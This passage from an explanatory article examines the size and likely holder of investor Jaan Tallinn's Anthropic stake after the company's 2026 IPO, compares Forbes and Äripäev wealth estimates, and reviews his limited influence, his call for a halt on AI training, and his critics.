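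The multiple of 305 depends on Tallinn still having every share he bought. If he has sold or given some away, he bought more than 188 million shares, his average cost was lower and each remaining share has gained more. The $60 million is also an estimate.

Lichtenberg calculates from Anthropic's IPO filing that the company had about 16.9 billion shares in June 2026, including those it would have to issue for options and convertible notes. Tallinn's stake was therefore about 1.1 percent, a little more than three-quarters the size of a typical co-founder's.

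### Why the Estonian estimate is lower

Äripäev put Tallinn's whole fortune at €10.3 billion on 16 September 2026. At that day's exchange rate of €0.87 to the dollar, Forbes's figure for his Anthropic stake alone comes to €15.9 billion.

Most of the gap comes from the share price. Anthropic had no stock-market price in September, so Äripäev had to value the stake some other way. The Baltic Course reported in 2018 that the newspaper's ranking takes account of start-ups' funding rounds, which suggests it used the Series H price. At that price, the stake was worth about €9.65 billion on Forbes's share count. Adding the €644 million that Baltic News reported from an earlier list, which didn't count Anthropic, gives almost exactly €10.3 billion.

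The match could be partly luck, since Tallinn's other investments have probably changed in value too. But if Äripäev used the Series H price, the two estimates imply roughly the same number of shares. The first-day close was 65 percent higher than the Series H price.

Äripäev's total also doesn't cover all of his wealth. An earlier Äripäev ranking left out real estate and money in the bank, according to ERR News' *Business daily*.

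### What the stockholder table can show

Anthropic had to publish a table of its main owners in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before an IPO. US rules require the table to name directors, the most senior executives and anyone who beneficially owns more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares. The filing must also identify shareholders who are selling in the offering.

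Tallinn could own 188 million shares without meeting any of these conditions, because he is not a director or an executive and 5 percent of the company would be around 850 million shares. His absence from the table would show only that he is below the threshold and holds no such post. Benjamin Mann, who has been with Anthropic since its founding, isn't in the table either, so the size of his stake is unknown. The filings do disclose some far larger stakes, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the percentages those owners are expected to hold after the offering.

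The table lists beneficial owners, so the main entry for a large investor may name a person even if the shares are registered to a company. A footnote usually names the company.

The investors' rights agreement is a better place to look for the holder of record. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it among the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with the S-1. These agreements give early investors rights such as access to company information, and usually include a schedule of investors' legal names. If Anthropic published the schedule, it should show whether Tallinn or a company signed.

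### Tallinn, Metaplanet or another company

Semafor credits the investment to Tallinn and doesn't mention a company. That is only weak evidence that he bought the shares in his own name, because journalists often name the person behind a private company instead of the company itself.

The obvious alternative is Metaplanet, the company Tallinn usually uses to buy into start-ups. Its long-term assets grew by more than €300 million over 2021 and 2022, the years of the two Anthropic rounds, so it could have afforded the shares, but those totals don't show what it bought. Äripäev lists Metaplanet, but not ASI, among the keywords for its September article, along with several start-ups and other investment companies. A keyword shows only that a company is relevant to the article, which also covers Tallinn's other investments.

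Äripäev's reporting is slight evidence against Metaplanet being the holder. Its earlier list named Metaplanet as one of the companies behind Tallinn's €644 million, yet the newspaper said in September 2026 that it was counting his Anthropic stake for the first time. If Metaplanet owned the shares, the earlier estimate would probably have included at least part of their value. However, Metaplanet may have recorded them at their purchase price, which would have made the stake easy to overlook.

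Tallinn could also have used a company such as Soft Park Investments, or moved the shares after buying them. Metaware Capital, which he registered in 2025, is too new to have invested in either round but could have received the shares later. The most likely holders are Metaplanet and Tallinn himself, and little evidence favors one over the other. Metaplanet's full annual reports for 2021 and 2022 could settle the question if their notes list its main investments.

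### Why ASI is very unlikely

The accounts of Tallinn's investment don't mention ASI, Annus, Heinla or Kasesalu, and Anthropic isn't on ASI's lists of investments. The size of the investment also makes ASI an implausible buyer. Tallinn's $60 million (about €50 million) was more than a third of ASI's total assets at the end of 2020. ASI had typically put no more than €2 million into a start-up, and had since moved most of its venture investing into outside funds.

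ASI's later accounts are even harder to reconcile with a stake of this size. *В портфеле лидера ТОПа самых богатых есть инвестиции* (2026), in Äripäev's Russian-language sister paper Деловые ведомости, says in a photo caption that Anthropic's value had risen nearly fifteenfold in a year and a half. Working back from the Series H price, 188 million shares would have been worth at least $740 million in early 2025, more than three times ASI's total assets of €187 million at the end of 2024. Anthropic's value may have jumped between the end of 2024 and early 2025, but ASI's assets grew by only about €8 million in all of 2024. In 2017, ASI recorded its unlisted EcoFleet stake at an estimated market value. If it still used that method, an Anthropic stake this large would have dominated its accounts.

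None of this rules out a small, separate purchase by ASI or another of its founders. ASI could also own Anthropic shares indirectly through a venture fund, or buy them on the stock market now that Anthropic is listed.

### Did his money displace anyone else's?

Tallinn planned to displace money from investors who didn't care about safety. An early investor can also get to know the founders and press them to be careful.

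Tallinn had reservations about Anthropic from the start. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation". Another competitor could push every company to develop AI faster.

Tallinn's hope and his worry depend on different assumptions about what would have happened without him. If other investors would have funded Anthropic anyway, he may have displaced careless investors and added little to the race. If they wouldn't have, he displaced nobody and helped create a competitor. Anthropic may also have started without his money, but later or smaller.

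At least one other early investor shared his concerns. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, said in a statement to the New York Times that he and his wife had invested to promote safety (quoted in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). Tallinn might therefore have displaced some money from people who were also worried. Any profit-seeking investors he kept out could have invested in a rival instead.

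Displacing other investors' money also became much harder for Tallinn as Anthropic grew. His money could have covered almost half of the Series A, but the IPO and a private share sale alongside it raised about 1,800 times his total investment. Any lasting effect he had therefore probably came from shaping the company early on.

### "Plan A failed"

By 2023 Tallinn had given up on this plan. His Future of Life Institute had organised an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and other companies he had funded didn't sign. He complained that people in the industry were worried in private but avoided public steps that would address the danger. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company never signs petitions as a matter of policy.

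Tallinn still considered Anthropic far more careful than its competitors. The company had delayed the release of its Claude chatbot to deal with safety concerns, and it supported the idea of government oversight. But he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone else, should be building such dangerous systems. He wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies could use to train new models.

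Tallinn described his influence over Anthropic as small in a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, who hosts the Manifold podcast. Anthropic had recently held back a powerful model, Mythos, and Tallinn welcomed this as a company resisting the pressure to release everything quickly. When Hsu asked whether he had played a part, Tallinn said "not directly". He said that each stakeholder had "less and less voice" as the company grew, and that events were hard to follow from outside San Francisco.

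Hsu also repeated an AI-generated claim that Tallinn had a permanent observer's seat on Anthropic's board. Tallinn didn't confirm or deny it, so the interview is poor evidence for the claim. The New York Times reported that Moskovitz served as a board observer.

Tallinn's shares give him little formal power either. According to Anthropic's S-1, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and an independent trust elects a majority of the board.

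### The call for a halt, and his critics

In December 2026 Tallinn told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people failed to keep AI under control. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) summarises the interview. Tallinn argued that AI is improving exponentially because it now helps to build more AI, and that this process has to stop, though people could keep using current models during the halt. He praised the Trump administration for stopping the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

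A complete halt goes much further than the limit on computing power that Tallinn supported in 2023. Such a limit might have had little effect unless governments set it very low, because most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to an Anthropic co-founder. Halting all training would avoid the need to choose a limit, but governments would have to enforce a far more costly rule.

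Semafor's interviewer doubted that regulation could work, since building dangerous AI might soon require only a laptop. He preferred that the US government develop advanced AI itself. Alondra Nelson, who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was more hopeful about regulation and wanted companies to disclose more about their data and models.

The BBC also reported two general criticisms of the AI industry's warnings and calls for regulation. Some people think the largest developers want rules to protect their lead, and others regard dire predictions as advertising for a powerful product. The first criticism is somewhat plausible in Tallinn's case, because a halt that left current models on sale would help preserve Anthropic's position. But such a halt could also hurt him financially, since Anthropic's share price presumably reflects hopes for better models.

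The charge of advertising fits Tallinn less well. In 2011, a decade before Anthropic existed, he put the chance of human extinction from an AI disaster at 10 percent or more, according to Деловые ведомости's *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026), a report on a Wall Street Journal profile of him.

Other critics reject the idea that Anthropic is a safe company to back. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Nobel and Turing Award winners signed a statement to that effect shortly before the IPO. The statement was about Anthropic, not Tallinn, but it challenges his main reason for investing. His own view in 2023 was not far from theirs. He thought Anthropic was the most careful AI company but doubted that this was enough.
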